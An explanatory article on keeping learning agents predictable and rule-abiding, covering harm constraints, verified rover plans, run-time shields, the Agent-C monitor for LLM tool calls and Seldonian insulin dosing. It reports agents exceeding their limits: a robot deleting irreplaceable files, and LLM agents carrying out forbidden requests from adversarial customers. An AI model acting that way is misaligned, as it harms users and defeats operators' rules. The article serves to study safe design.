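# How agents can learn from experience and stay predictable to the people who use them

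## What it means for an agent to learn and remain predictable

A software agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, and many agents keep learning after they are released. For example, a mail assistant might track where its user files her messages and start filing new ones the same way. In one busy week, she drags three notices from her daughter's school into a folder called "Later". The assistant learns the pattern, and a month later it moves a notice about an early closing into that folder, where she finds it the next morning. She never asked the assistant to do this, but it hadn't malfunctioned, because its job was to learn from what she did.

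The story is invented, but the technology in it is old. *Adaptive Interfaces and Agents* (Jameson, 2008) describes I-EMS, a prototype mail sorter that learns how a person files messages and predicts a folder for each new one. I-EMS sorts the inbox only tentatively, showing a one-line explanation of each prediction, and the user either clicks to accept the folder or drags the message somewhere else. Jameson points out that even the best learned rules will sometimes get a message wrong, so the designer has to keep the consequences of a wrong guess small.

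Adaptation here means any lasting change in how an agent acts that results from its experience or from feedback. A user who changes a setting also changes what a program does, but this isn't adaptation because the program hasn't learned anything. Jameson calls such a system "adaptable" rather than "adaptive". The agent's policy is the rule, written or learned, by which it chooses its actions. The user is the person the agent works for or with. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and is responsible for it, which in an office might be the IT department.

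A reward signal is a number that training uses to make some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user. The two are easy to confuse, and many problems start where they differ. Suppose the mail assistant's training rewards every message that the user leaves where the assistant put it. The school notice then earns full reward, even though she left it there only because she hadn't seen it.

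### Where an agent can change

Many current agents consist of a language model (a neural network that produces text) and ordinary software around it. Training can change the agent's model weights, which are the numbers inside the network. The agent's memory can also change, meaning the notes and records it stores and reads back later. Its tools can change too. These are the programs it can call, such as a calendar or a search engine, and sometimes programs it has written itself. Finally, its workflow can change, meaning the order in which it does things and the points at which it stops to check or ask.

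The habit with the school notices could be stored in any of these places and would look the same to the user, but how to fix it depends heavily on where it is. A person can find and delete a line in memory that reads "school notices go to Later". If the habit is in the weights, there is no such line, so the operator must usually go back to an earlier saved version or train again. Tools and workflow are readable, but a small edit there can have wide effects. If the assistant drops the step in which it asks for confirmation, that affects every message, not just the school's. Researchers have since measured harm in agents that alter these parts of themselves as they work.

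### Three meanings of "predictable"

An agent can be predictable in three senses. It can keep to stated rules, such as never deleting a message. It can change in ways that leave its user's mental model (her working beliefs about when the agent is right and what it will do) still useful to her. Or it can behave in use as its operator's tests predicted. People who promise a predictable agent may have only one of these senses in mind. For example, *Decision-Theoretic User Interface Generation* (Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock, 2008) calls an adaptive algorithm predictable if it follows a strategy that users can easily model in their heads, such as promoting the items they used most recently. That definition works well for a toolbar, but it doesn't address whether the strategy is safe or whether the results of a laboratory test would hold in an office.

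An agent can easily have one of these properties without another. Microsoft's Smart Menus, another of Jameson's examples, hid a rarely used option until the user had picked it once, and hid it again if she then stopped using it. The rule is short and a program can follow it perfectly, but someone who opened the "Insert" menu expecting to see "Field" would still find it missing, and would have to click on a pair of arrows to get it back.

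An agent can also be predictable and still break its rules. For example, a program might free disk space by always deleting the oldest files first, so its user can say in advance which file will go next. If that file has no backup and the operator has forbidden deleting such files, the program will break the operator's rule in a way the user could foresee.

An operator's tests can correctly predict how well an agent will perform even as the user's expectations of it become less accurate. Suppose an operator tries a new version of a mail assistant on a large set of old messages, and it files 94 in 100 correctly, where the old version filed 90. It does equally well in use, so the test was a good one. But the user had learned that the old version never misfiled an invoice and had stopped checking, and some of the new version's errors are on invoices. So her mental model is less accurate than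 before, even though the assistant files more mail correctly. Tests can also mispredict performance while the agent still follows its rules. An assistant tested only on English office mail may file a bilingual family's messages badly and still obey a rule never to delete one.

An agent that learns in use poses a further difficulty that ordinary software doesn't. If the operator tests it on Monday, the user has a somewhat different agent by Friday. The test results are evidence about Friday's agent only if the operator also knows how much its policy can change between tests.

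One way to supply that knowledge is principled adaptation, which follows stated rules about what may change, what may not, and what test a change must pass. For the mail assistant, the operator might let the folder predictions change but not the power to delete or send, and might require that any new set of predictions do at least as well as the old on the last two hundred messages that the user filed by hand. Gordon's rover plans, which a program verifies again after every change, are a much stricter case. Having a test does not guarantee that it is a good one. The two hundred messages may include no invoices, in which case the test would not check how the assistant files them. The user's mental model is also unprotected unless someone writes a requirement about it, and in practice that is the easiest part to leave out.

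### From a call to arms to a symposium

Weld and Etzioni (1994) argued for rules in *The First Law of Robotics*, which they described as a "call to arms". They argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone could make them credibly safe. In one of their scenarios, a software robot has orders to bring disk use below 90 per cent, but no instructions about its owner's documents. It succeeds, and the owner then discovers that it deleted irreplaceable documents without backing them up.

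Their remedy was a constraint that they wrote as dont-disturb(C), where C is some condition on the world. Let W₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and Wⱼ the state after its j-th action. A plan satisfies the constraint if every instance of C that held in W₀ also holds in each Wⱼ. For the disk case, C reads "this file is on tape, or it still exists". The agent need not repair violations that were there before it started. That sounds like a loophole, but it has a useful consequence. With ordinary constraints there is no general procedure for deciding whether a set of them is consistent, whereas dont-disturb constraints can never contradict one another. (An agent that does nothing satisfies them all.)

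Before the planner adds an action, it compares each effect of that action with each constraint. If it finds a possible violation, it can show that the violation already existed, keep the harmful effect from occurring, take steps so that the effect does no harm, or refuse the action. The first two options are unavailable when the action would delete the only copy of a paper, because the file exists at the start and deletion always removes it. The agent must therefore archive the file first or find another way to free the space. If it can do neither, it must disobey. A weaker constraint, restore(C), requires only that the agent tidy up by the end, for instance by recompressing files it had decompressed. If this constraint conflicts with the user's order, the agent follows the order.

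Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function instead, and a calendar assistant later did weigh the utility of each outcome by its probability when deciding whether to act. They decided against this because an agent looking for the best plan may have to examine every plan, while theirs could stop at the first one that met the constraints. Their approach required the strong assumptions that the agent has complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has exactly the effects listed in its description. They didn't claim to have found the right way to formalise harm, and ended with a long list of open questions. Their 1994 paper is about keeping to rules when the agent doesn't learn and so has a fixed policy.

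Shneiderman and Maes (1997), in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, debated whether people should hand tasks to programs that learn their habits. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, had coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people point at visible objects and get immediate, reversible results. He wanted users to feel in control so that they would take responsibility for what they did. Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, replied that people were overloaded and would have to delegate. She said she wouldn't fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing it. She described an agent as a program that knows the individual user's habits, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does other things, and tracks the user's interests as they change. She also set two conditions, which she called understanding and control: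 the user must understand what the agent does and what its limits are, and must never feel out of control.

One of her examples is Kasbah, a marketplace at MIT in which agents bought and sold second-hand goods. A seller might tell an agent to ask $12 for a music CD, to go no lower than $9, and to hold out until near the end of two months. The seller can't foresee the sale price, but knows it won't be below $9.

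Shneiderman conceded what he called half a point, that adaptation below the surface was welcome "as long as it does not interfere with the user's prediction of behavior". A disk drive constantly rearranges where it stores things and a car engine adjusts itself to the temperature, but nobody minds because the file still comes back and the car still runs. This is a sensible distinction, but it concedes less than it seems to. A disk drive returns the same file wherever it stores it, while Maes's agents changed the result itself, such as which film to suggest, so the user had no fixed outcome to rely on.

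A device can be predictable to one person and not to another, as an accident at the second debate showed. Maes had cited Shneiderman's autofocus camera as a kind of agent. A colleague was taking pictures with that camera at the time, and nearly all of them came out blurred. The camera focused on whatever lay in a narrow area at the centre of the frame, and he didn't know this and had left that area on a poster behind the speakers. The camera followed its rule throughout, and Shneiderman could have foreseen the result. In 2008, Gajos and colleagues looked back on the controversy over adaptive interfaces and found little empirical evidence to inform it, and some of the results contradicted one another.

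In March 2002, AAAI, the American society for artificial intelligence research, held a symposium called *Safe Learning Agents*, one of nine it held in Palo Alto that month. The papers cover topics ranging from control theory and a driver's aid for cars to the things that monkeys fail to learn, and one is titled "Safe Learning Agents? Logic-Based Agents!" Another, "User-Agent Value Alignment", by Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter, treated the problem of making learning agents safe as one of communication between a person and a machine that sense the world in different terms.

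A car can't sense that its passenger feels sick. It can sense its own lane changes and changes of speed. Shapiro and Gervasio, in *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* (2003), summarised how one might bridge that gap. First the designer makes sure that the agent can affect the user's utility only through features that its reward also counts. If the passenger dislikes tailgating and the reward ignores following distance, the design fails at this step. Then the designer asks the user for assessments and sets the reward for each situation x that the agent can perceive to the user's expected utility for the corresponding real situation y:

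R(x) = E(U(y) | x)

An agent that maximises this reward will choose the action the user would prefer, given what it can perceive. Shapiro proved that a designer can always arrange this, since in the worst case x can include everything the agent does and observes, though the number of assessments may then become very large. The guarantee is attractive because it is available before the agent has learned anything. But it only covers whose interests the agent serves, so the passenger can't use it to predict when the car will change lanes. It also depends on her assessments being right and staying right.

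### The separation hypothesis

In *Separating Skills from Preference* (2002), Shapiro and Pat Langley developed what they called the separation hypothesis, that an effective way to build an agent is to "encode legal alternatives separately from preferences over those alternatives". A programmer writes down what the agent may do in each situation, and learning changes only the numbers the agent uses to rank those options. Chess programs had long worked this way, with fixed rules for legal moves and an adjustable score for judging which moves are good.

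Shapiro and Gervasio described a test on a simulated three-lane freeway with several hundred cars, one of which could learn. Its program, written in a language called Icarus, began with a fixed rule to brake if a collision was imminent. Later parts of the program gave the agent choices. Behind a slower car, for example, it could move left, move right, slow down or cruise, but not speed up. The researchers trained four drivers on this program, changing only the reward. The "airport" driver lost reward for departing from its target speed. The "safe" driver lost reward when a collision came closer in time, and the "reckless" driver gained reward from near misses. The "goldfish" driver, which had an imaginary fishbowl as luggage, lost reward for every manoeuvre.

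The agents learned to drive very differently, but even the reckless one could not simply run into the car in front, because no reward could switch off the braking clause. The structured program also left only 24 pairs of situation and action to learn about, few enough for an operator to read through, compared with more than 20,000 for an agent that could try any feasible action at any time. The structured agent learned about a hundred times faster and was still ahead after 250,000 steps, which surprised the researchers, who had expected the freer agent to overtake it eventually.

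The goldfish driver made the fewest lane changes that cut off a faster car, but it also had the shortest following distance of the four, similar to the airport driver's, because a driver who avoids changing speed tends to creep up on the car ahead. This tailgating was legal and followed from the reward, but nobody had asked for it, and a passenger who had requested a smooth ride would probably not have expected it. Here, separation kept the driver within the rules but did little to help the user predict its behavior.

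It also doesn't ensure that the preferences themselves are right. *Incomplete Contracts* (Hadfield, 2018) described the usual failure, in which a reward function matches what people value in the circumstances its designer considered, but not in others. Shapiro and Gervasio planned to let a passenger correct the car as it drove, with remarks like "Slow down!", and to track how often she still had to. They had not yet run the experiment, but they expected the corrections to fall towards a floor set by the best driving that the permitted actions allow. That floor is a real limitation, because if the permitted actions don't include what the passenger wants, the car can't learn to do it.

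Someone also has to write the list of permitted actions, and a freeway with six basic actions is an easy case. A language model has no such list inside it. What the model can do and what it tends to choose both depend on the same weights, so training meant to adjust one may shift the other. An operator can still keep a list outside the model by deciding which tools the agent may call and which calls need a person's approval. This restores some of the separation between what the agent can do and what it chooses, as long as the agent cannot edit the list.

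## Rover plans that are verified again after every change

Shapiro and Gervasio's freeway driver could learn which manoeuvres to prefer, but its programmers had fixed the list of manoeuvres. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Gordon, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, studied agents that change the plan itself. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not harm a human being. Gordon was answering the call that Weld and Etzioni had made in 1994, but their planner didn't learn. She wanted an agent that could learn in the field and confirm after each change that it still kept its operator's rules.

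### Three plans and two rules

Her example is a mission to another planet. A far rover collects samples and data and hands them to an intermediary rover, which takes them to a lander that transmits data to Earth. Each machine has a finite-state plan, which lists a few states, the actions the machine may take in each, and the conditions for moving between them. The far rover is collecting or delivering, the intermediary is receiving or delivering, and the lander is transmitting, pausing or receiving. At every time step, all three act at once, observe what the others did, and move to their next states.

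A joint state combines one state from each plan, so the team has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 of them. Because the numbers multiply, the total grows exponentially with the number of agents. In Gordon's experiments, three agents with 45 states each had 91,125 joint states, and a fourth such agent would have raised the total to about 4.1 million.

The team must keep two rules. The transmission rule is that the intermediary never delivers while the lander is transmitting, since the lander would then be taking in new data while sending old data to Earth:

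□¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit)

The delivery rule is that whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives:

□(F-deliver → ◇L-receive)

F, I and L stand for the far rover, the intermediary and the lander. The square means "at every step" and the diamond means "at this step or a later one". ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

The plans are tiny, but Gordon doubted that most readers could tell by looking at them whether the team keeps these rules. In model checking, a program explores everything that a finite model can do and either confirms that a rule holds or returns a counterexample, a sequence of actions that breaks it. For the transmission rule, the program starts from every possible initial joint state, follows every permitted transition, and looks for one on which the intermediary delivers and the lander transmits. The delivery rule is harder to check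 because no single step breaks it. But a plan with finitely many states that runs forever must eventually repeat a state, so the program looks for a loop in which the far rover has delivered and the lander never receives. Gordon's model checker found that the original plans keep both rules.

In Gordon's full procedure, the operator verifies the joint plan before launch and repairs it if it fails verification. Once the team is at work, whenever an agent changes its plan to cope with something unexpected, the team's most powerful computer, here the lander's, verifies the joint plan again. If the plan fails, the agent tries a different change or repairs the plan. Gordon assumed a simple kind of learning, in which a program makes small random changes to a plan, one at a time, and keeps a result that performs well enough.

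### Changes that need no new check

A full check can be slow, and a rover may have to respond quickly. Gordon therefore looked for changes that can never break a rule, so that the agent can skip the check. Suppose the lander's transmitter fails and the lander deletes the action L-transmit from its plan. Let S be the joint plan before the change and S′ the plan after it, and let L(S) be the set of all action sequences that S permits. A deletion can remove sequences but can't create any, so

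L(S′) ⊆ L(S)

If every sequence in L(S) obeyed a rule, every sequence in the smaller set obeys it too, whatever the rule and the size of the plan.

A deletion cannot break the delivery rule. If it cuts the route between the far rover's delivery and the lander's receipt, it removes the whole sequence that used that route. The remaining sequences were all permitted before the deletion, and all of them obeyed the rule.

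The proof doesn't show that the smaller plan is useful. A lander without a transmitter would satisfy the transmission rule but send nothing to Earth. Deletions could even leave no permitted sequence at all, and the plan would then satisfy every rule because no sequence would be left to break one. Gordon noted that a learner has to check for this, and she was still developing a fast way to do so.

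### Changes that can break a rule

Additions are riskier. If an agent adds a reachable transition on which the intermediary delivers while the lander transmits, the plan breaks the transmission rule immediately. But a plan can also start to break a rule without gaining any new action, as one of Gordon's operators shows. (An operator in this sense is a type of change to a plan, not the person who runs the agent.)

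The "stay" operator makes an agent remain in its current state under a condition that used to move it to another. This can be useful if, for example, the intermediary gets stuck at the lander and can't return to meet the far rover, because it then needs a plan that keeps it in its delivering state. Gordon proved that when there is only one plan, this change can't break a rule of the form "never do X", because it doesn't make any new action reachable.

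The stay operator can break a rule of the form "X is eventually followed by Y". In her counterexample, the rule is that action a must eventually be followed by action d. In the original plan, action b brings the agent to state 2, a takes it to state 3, and d follows. The stay operator deletes the transition from state 2 to state 3, so a now leads back to state 2. The agent can then do b and repeat a forever without reaching d.

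When each agent keeps its own plan, the stay operator can break "never" rules as well. Suppose the far rover delivers, the intermediary receives and the lander transmits in the same step. Under the original plans, the intermediary then moves to its delivering state and the lander to its receiving state. If the lander has edited its plan to stay in its transmitting state instead, the team reaches the joint state (delivering, delivering, transmitting). In that state the intermediary must deliver and the lander can transmit, so the team can break the transmission rule on its next step. Someone who inspected only the lander's plan would see nothing wrong with it. Deletion remains safe in this setting.

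### Checking only what a change affects

For the risky changes, Gordon wrote incremental reverification algorithms, which recheck only the parts of the plan that a change could have affected. After a change to one transition, the program starts from the joint states that contain the altered state, rather than from the beginning of the mission, and at first follows only the altered action.

If the change only adds an action to an existing transition, the program has far less to check. For a "never" rule, it only confirms that the added action isn't the forbidden one. For an "eventually" rule, it makes a few tests on that one transition. Suppose the lander always received on this transition, and the change would let it pause there instead. The program rejects the change because an earlier delivery by the far rover may have depended on that receipt. It doesn't check whether the lander would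 have received later in the plan anyway, which keeps the test very fast but means that the program rejects some harmless changes.

This quick test for "eventually" rules gave the largest speedup, about half a billion-fold. Gordon measured it on a Sun Ultra 10 workstation with three randomly generated agents of 45 states each, which shared one joint plan and had twelve joint actions. She used five rules and ran six trials on each. A full check took about 48 minutes on average, and the quick test took about six millionths of a second. A change that breaks the rule can't pass the quick test, but half of the test's verdicts in these trials were false alarms, as were a third in trials with agents of 25 states. Gordon argued that an agent could try a long series of changes in less time than one full check takes.

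The speedup was so large in large part because the full check was slow in these trials. It kept running until it had found every violation, more than 12,500 in the average trial, and each violation set off a further search. In another experiment, Gordon made more general changes to agents with separate plans, and none of the changes happened to break a rule. The full check of an "eventually" rule then took 0.77 seconds and the incremental one 0.09 seconds, about eight times faster. That speedup is still useful, and it is probably a better guide for an operator whose plans usually still obey the rules after a change.

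### What the proofs leave out

The guarantee covers only the rules that someone wrote down, and only as written. The delivery rule, for example, is presumably meant to get the far rover's samples to the lander. But Gordon lists as permitted a sequence in which the far rover delivers, the intermediary receives and the lander performs its "receive" action all in the same step. This satisfies the formula, although the samples have only reached the intermediary. The model checker worked correctly, but the formula it checked is weaker than the rule's purpose. The formula also contains no deadline, so a lander that performed "receive" ten years later would still satisfy it. Gordon's method could not yet handle time limits or plans that involve chance.

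The method also requires a finite model. It assumes that the machines act in step and can observe or learn of one another's relevant actions. If dust blocked a signal between two of them, the proof might no longer apply to the machines, even though it would still be correct about the model. Many agents also have no finite plan to search. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes verification in advance as currently impractical for whole systems that contain a large language model.

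Gordon also left plan repair for future work. A counterexample shows how the team could break a rule, but not which part of the plan the agent should change. An agent that finds no acceptable change has to keep its old plan, even if that plan no longer suits the conditions.

Motorola researchers Miller, Massey and Gardner proposed a compromise in *Safe Adaptation in an Automotive Vehicle*, presented at the 2002 symposium on safe learning agents. They described an assistant that would warn distracted drivers and adapt to each driver and car. They would prove whatever constraints they could and monitor the others while the car was in use. They would also run each adapted agent alongside the older one until they had enough experience to trust it. They were only starting the project and had no results. They also didn't know how much experience would be enough, a question that statistical tests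 of a changed policy can help to answer.

### Shields that check each action

Another response is to leave the policy unverified and check its actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal. A shield is a separate program that stands between the agent and its environment. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the agent choose and replace the choice only if it is unsafe. Either way, the operator can retrain the policy or swap it for another without proving anything new about it.

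One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to one litre a second flows out. While the inlet valve is open, one to two litres a second flow in. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because as much as six litres could enter in three seconds while nothing flowed out, and the tank might overflow before the agent could close the valve.

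To build the shield, a program combines the rule with a rough model of the environment and treats the result as a game. It finds the states from which the agent can keep the rule forever, even if the environment always makes the worst move the model allows. The shield permits only actions that lead to those states. The game for the tank had 602 states, and the program computed the shield in less than a second.

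Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the tank, on robots in small grid worlds, on a simulated car and on the Atari game Seaquest. The shielded car never hit a wall, while an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing how well the agent performed. In most of the tests, the shielded agents also learned faster.

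Gordon had considered checking for forbidden actions at run time, but objected that if the check blocks part of a plan, nobody has shown that the remaining plan is a good one. Alshiekh and colleagues partly met this objection by letting the agent rank its preferred actions, so that the shield could take the highest-ranked safe one. If none of them is safe, the shield chooses a safe action itself, which may not be a good one for the task. In their tests, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, but the test worlds were small and simulated.

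The shield has to stay on after training, because an agent whose unsafe choices were always corrected may keep making them. Even an agent that loses reward for each correction may not stop completely. Shielding doesn't require a finite model of the agent, but the designer needs a model of the environment instead, and the guarantee depends on that model. If the real tank fills faster than the model allows, the shield may act too late. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), a survey, reports that large environments lead to long computations and enormous tables, and that nobody can compute a shield in advance for an environment that is partly unknown.

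These shields enforce only "never" rules. They couldn't enforce the delivery rule, because at any moment the delivery to the lander might still happen later. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes run-time shields for learned policies under a wider class of rules, called omega-regular, which includes "eventually" rules.

### Formal rules for language-model agents

Researchers have since applied run-time checks to agents built on language models. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system for agents that call tools, such as programs that look up orders or issue refunds. The operator writes rules about the sequence of these calls. For example, the agent may retrieve an order's details only after it has identified the customer, and only if the customer owns the order.

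Agent-C keeps a record of every call, its result and the relevant facts in the shop's database. When the model proposes a call, a logic solver checks whether the agent could still finish without breaking a rule after making it. If not, Agent-C rejects the call before it runs and has the model generate another. After a limited number of failures, it issues an error. A run can end normally only if the agent has met every rule, so Agent-C can also enforce rules that require one call to follow another.

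Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 simulated retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, in which another language model played the customer. Agents using it broke no rules in any test. The table gives the results for two commercial models on these ordinary tasks.

| Model and tasks | No rule broken, without Agent-C | Task completed within the rules, without Agent-C | Task completed within the rules, with Agent-C |
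|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The difference was larger when the customer was trying to make the agent break a rule. On 17 such retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C followed the rules in four and carried out the forbidden request in five. With Agent-C, it carried out none of the forbidden requests. Kamath and colleagues didn't test an agent that learns, but the guarantee held for all five models they tried, including three smaller open ones. This is some evidence that an operator could replace or retrain the model and still rely on the agent to follow the rules.

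With Agent-C, both commercial models followed the rules but still failed more than half of the airline tasks. The checks also slowed one of the open models, which took an average of 480 seconds per ordinary task instead of 333. The same model completed slightly more airline tasks with a competing rule-based guard than with Agent-C, but with that guard it broke the rules in about a fifth of the airline tasks.

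As with Gordon's rovers, the guarantee applies to the formula and not to the plain-English policy. The shop's policy required refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues' formula accepts the original method or any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so the shop would need another check for that. Agent-C also controls only the calls, so an agent could obey every rule about refunds and still tell a customer something false about them.

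Rules about the past also depend on an accurate record of it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined whether the attack records in existing security benchmarks are good enough for testing such rules, and concluded that the rules can't be enforced without reliable records of where information came from. Suppose a rule forbids an agent from sending money to an account number it found in an incoming email. A monitor can't apply this rule if the record shows the number but not its origin.

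Simpler logics can't directly express some promises that an operator might want to make. *SoK* explains that a basic temporal logic can express the rule that an alarm must sound within a set number of steps after drift begins, but not a limit on the rate of false alarms over the last thousand cases, because that requires a logic that supports counting.

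## Insulin dosing that changes only when the data support it

Gordon's proofs and the shield for the water tank depended on a model of everything that could happen, and nobody has such a model of a person's metabolism. The same meal and insulin dose can lead to different blood sugar levels on different days, so no program can prove in advance that a new dose will do no harm. It can only gather evidence, and the operator needs a rule for how much evidence is enough.

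People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, and many inject a dose before each meal. If the dose is too small, their blood sugar stays high, which harms them over the long term. If it is too large, their blood sugar can fall low enough to cause confusion, coma or death. A bolus calculator is a program that recommends the dose. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), experimented with a simple one:

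dose = (current blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR

Someone has to set CF and CR for each patient. If a patient's blood sugar is on target and she is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, a CR of 10 gives her 6 units of insulin and a CR of 8.5 gives her about 7. For the simulated patient in the experiment, settings with a CR of 10 were close to ideal, while settings with a CR of 8.5 often caused dangerously low blood sugar. A doctor can only guess the right values at first, so a calculator that could learn them from the patient's records would be useful.

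### Limiting the risk of a bad change

Training the calculator with a reward that penalises low blood sugar doesn't guarantee a better dosing policy. The learning algorithm can only estimate the reward that a policy will earn, and with few data it may choose a policy that looks good by luck but earns less reward than the current one. This can happen however heavy the penalty is.

Thomas and colleagues proposed what they call a Seldonian algorithm, after Hari Seldon, a character in Asimov's novels. The user states an undesirable behaviour as a function g, where g(θ) ≤ 0 means that the policy θ is acceptable. The user also chooses δ, the tolerated probability of an unacceptable result. The designer must then build an algorithm a that satisfies the following condition when it learns from data D:

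Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

For insulin, g was the average amount of low blood sugar under the new policy minus the average amount under the baseline, the policy already in use. With δ = 0.05, the probability that the algorithm adopts a policy that increases low blood sugar is at most 5 per cent. The patient's risk of low blood sugar on a given day is a different quantity, and may be considerable even under the baseline. The framework doesn't guarantee that a bad change will never happen. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) wrote in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, an earlier version of the paper, that such a guarantee is impossible in general.

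The algorithm usually divides the data into two parts. It uses one part to find a candidate policy that should perform well and is likely to pass the test. It uses the other to calculate how bad g could plausibly be for that candidate. If that worst plausible value is acceptable, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the operator can keep the baseline.

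Dividing the records matters because a search favours policies that look good by chance. Suppose an algorithm compares a thousand policies that are all as good as the baseline. Some will look better on any given set of records, and the one that looks best may seem a great improvement. Testing the chosen policy on records that the search didn't use avoids this bias.

Thomas and colleagues used the two-part method to predict the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 of each other, with about 95 per cent probability.

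### Judging a new policy from old records

The algorithm has to evaluate a new dosing policy before any patient uses it. The usual procedure, described in *Lecture 15* (Brunskill, 2019), is to estimate the new policy's performance from old records, calculate a cautious lower bound from that estimate, and change the policy only if the bound is good enough.

The estimate comes from importance sampling, which gives more weight to records of actions that the new policy would take more often than the old one did. If the old policy took an action with probability b and the new one would take it with probability e, each record of that action counts e/b times.

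Suppose a calculator picks one of two doses at random each day, the standard dose with probability 80 per cent and a smaller one with probability 20 per cent. A candidate policy would reverse these probabilities. A day with the standard dose then has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and a day with the smaller dose has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If standard days score 0.5 and smaller-dose days score 0.7, a hundred days in the expected proportions give

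(80 × 0.25 × 0.5 + 20 × 4 × 0.7) / 100 = 0.66

This is the score that the candidate would earn in use, but most of the estimate comes from only 20 days. If the smaller dose came up on 15 days, the estimate would be 0.53, and on 25 days it would be 0.79. The whole difference is due to chance, because neither dose has become better or worse.

The problem is much worse when a policy makes many decisions in a row, because the weights multiply. A sequence of ten smaller doses would have a weight of 4¹⁰, or about a million, and the old policy would produce it about once in ten million attempts. An estimate from a few hundred sequences will usually be far too low and occasionally far too high. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, cite a finding that the amount of data this method needs to improve a policy safely grows exponentially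 with the number of decisions.

Importance sampling also can't evaluate an action that the old policy never took, since there are no records to weight. If a patient has used the same CR and CF every day, the algorithm can't use her records to estimate how other values would work.

### How many trials are enough

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a method that lets the user choose a minimum performance and a tolerated probability of falling below it. The paper tests the method on two simple simulated tasks and on real data from digital marketing. The 2019 framework also lets the user set limits on measures other than overall performance, such as the amount of low blood sugar.

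One way to calculate a cautious lower bound is Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the following bound is too high with probability at most δ:

lower bound = average score − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Suppose the baseline policy is known to score 0.55 on average, the new policy averages 0.62 in its trials, and the operator tolerates a 5 per cent chance of error. With 100 trials, the square-root term is about 0.12, so the lower bound is about 0.50. The new policy might be worse than the baseline, so the operator refuses the change. With 500 trials and the same average, the lower bound is about 0.57 and the operator accepts. The bound reaches 0.55 at about 306 trials. The new policy may be equally good in all these cases, so a refusal means only that the operator doesn't have enough evidence yet.

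Importance sampling requires more trials because weighted scores can exceed 1. In the example with two doses, a score of 0.7 with a weight of 4 becomes 2.8. If weighted scores can range from 0 to 4, the margin is four times as wide, and the operator needs sixteen times as many trials, or about 4,900, to get the same margin as before.

Student's t-test usually needs far fewer trials because it uses how much the scores actually vary rather than how much they could. If the scores in the first example have a standard deviation of 0.2, the lower bound after 100 trials is about 0.59, and the change passes. However, the t-test assumes that the average score follows a bell curve, which is only approximately true, and a few records with very large weights can make the approximation poor. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if its guarantee depends on a reasonable assumption like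 this one, as the insulin algorithm's did.

### The simulated patient

For the insulin experiment, Thomas and colleagues used a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in early tests of diabetes treatments. Their simulated adult ate three meals a day, of random sizes and at random times. They assumed that a doctor had proposed a CR between 8.5 and 11 and a CF between 10 and 15, and the calculator drew a new pair from these ranges each day. The main objective penalised distance from a target of 108 milligrams of sugar per decilitre of blood, twice as heavily below the target as above it. The safety test counted only the penalty for falling below the target.

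In this experiment, the algorithm had only 27 candidates, each covering a quarter of the doctor's range, so it tested them all on the same records instead of dividing the data. To keep the total risk within 5 per cent, it split that risk equally among 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the baseline. Each bound could then fail with a probability of only about 0.18 per cent, and meeting this stricter standard requires more data. In the Hoeffding example, an operator who tested 27 candidates would need about 640 trials instead of 306.

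To evaluate each candidate by importance sampling, the algorithm ignored the days on which the settings had fallen outside that candidate's range and counted the other days equally. Sixty days of records left only about 15 for each candidate. To make the estimates less noisy, Thomas and colleagues used a second, similar simulated patient to predict each day's result, so that chance affected mainly the gap between prediction and outcome. They couldn't use the second patient to choose the doses, because the settings that suited it best caused frequent low blood sugar in the first.

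In 200 runs of the experiment, the algorithm sometimes found an acceptable change after one month of data and always found one after about five months. It never adopted a policy that made low blood sugar more common. A comparison algorithm that used the same estimates but had no safety test changed the policy every time. When it had little data, it often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised this.

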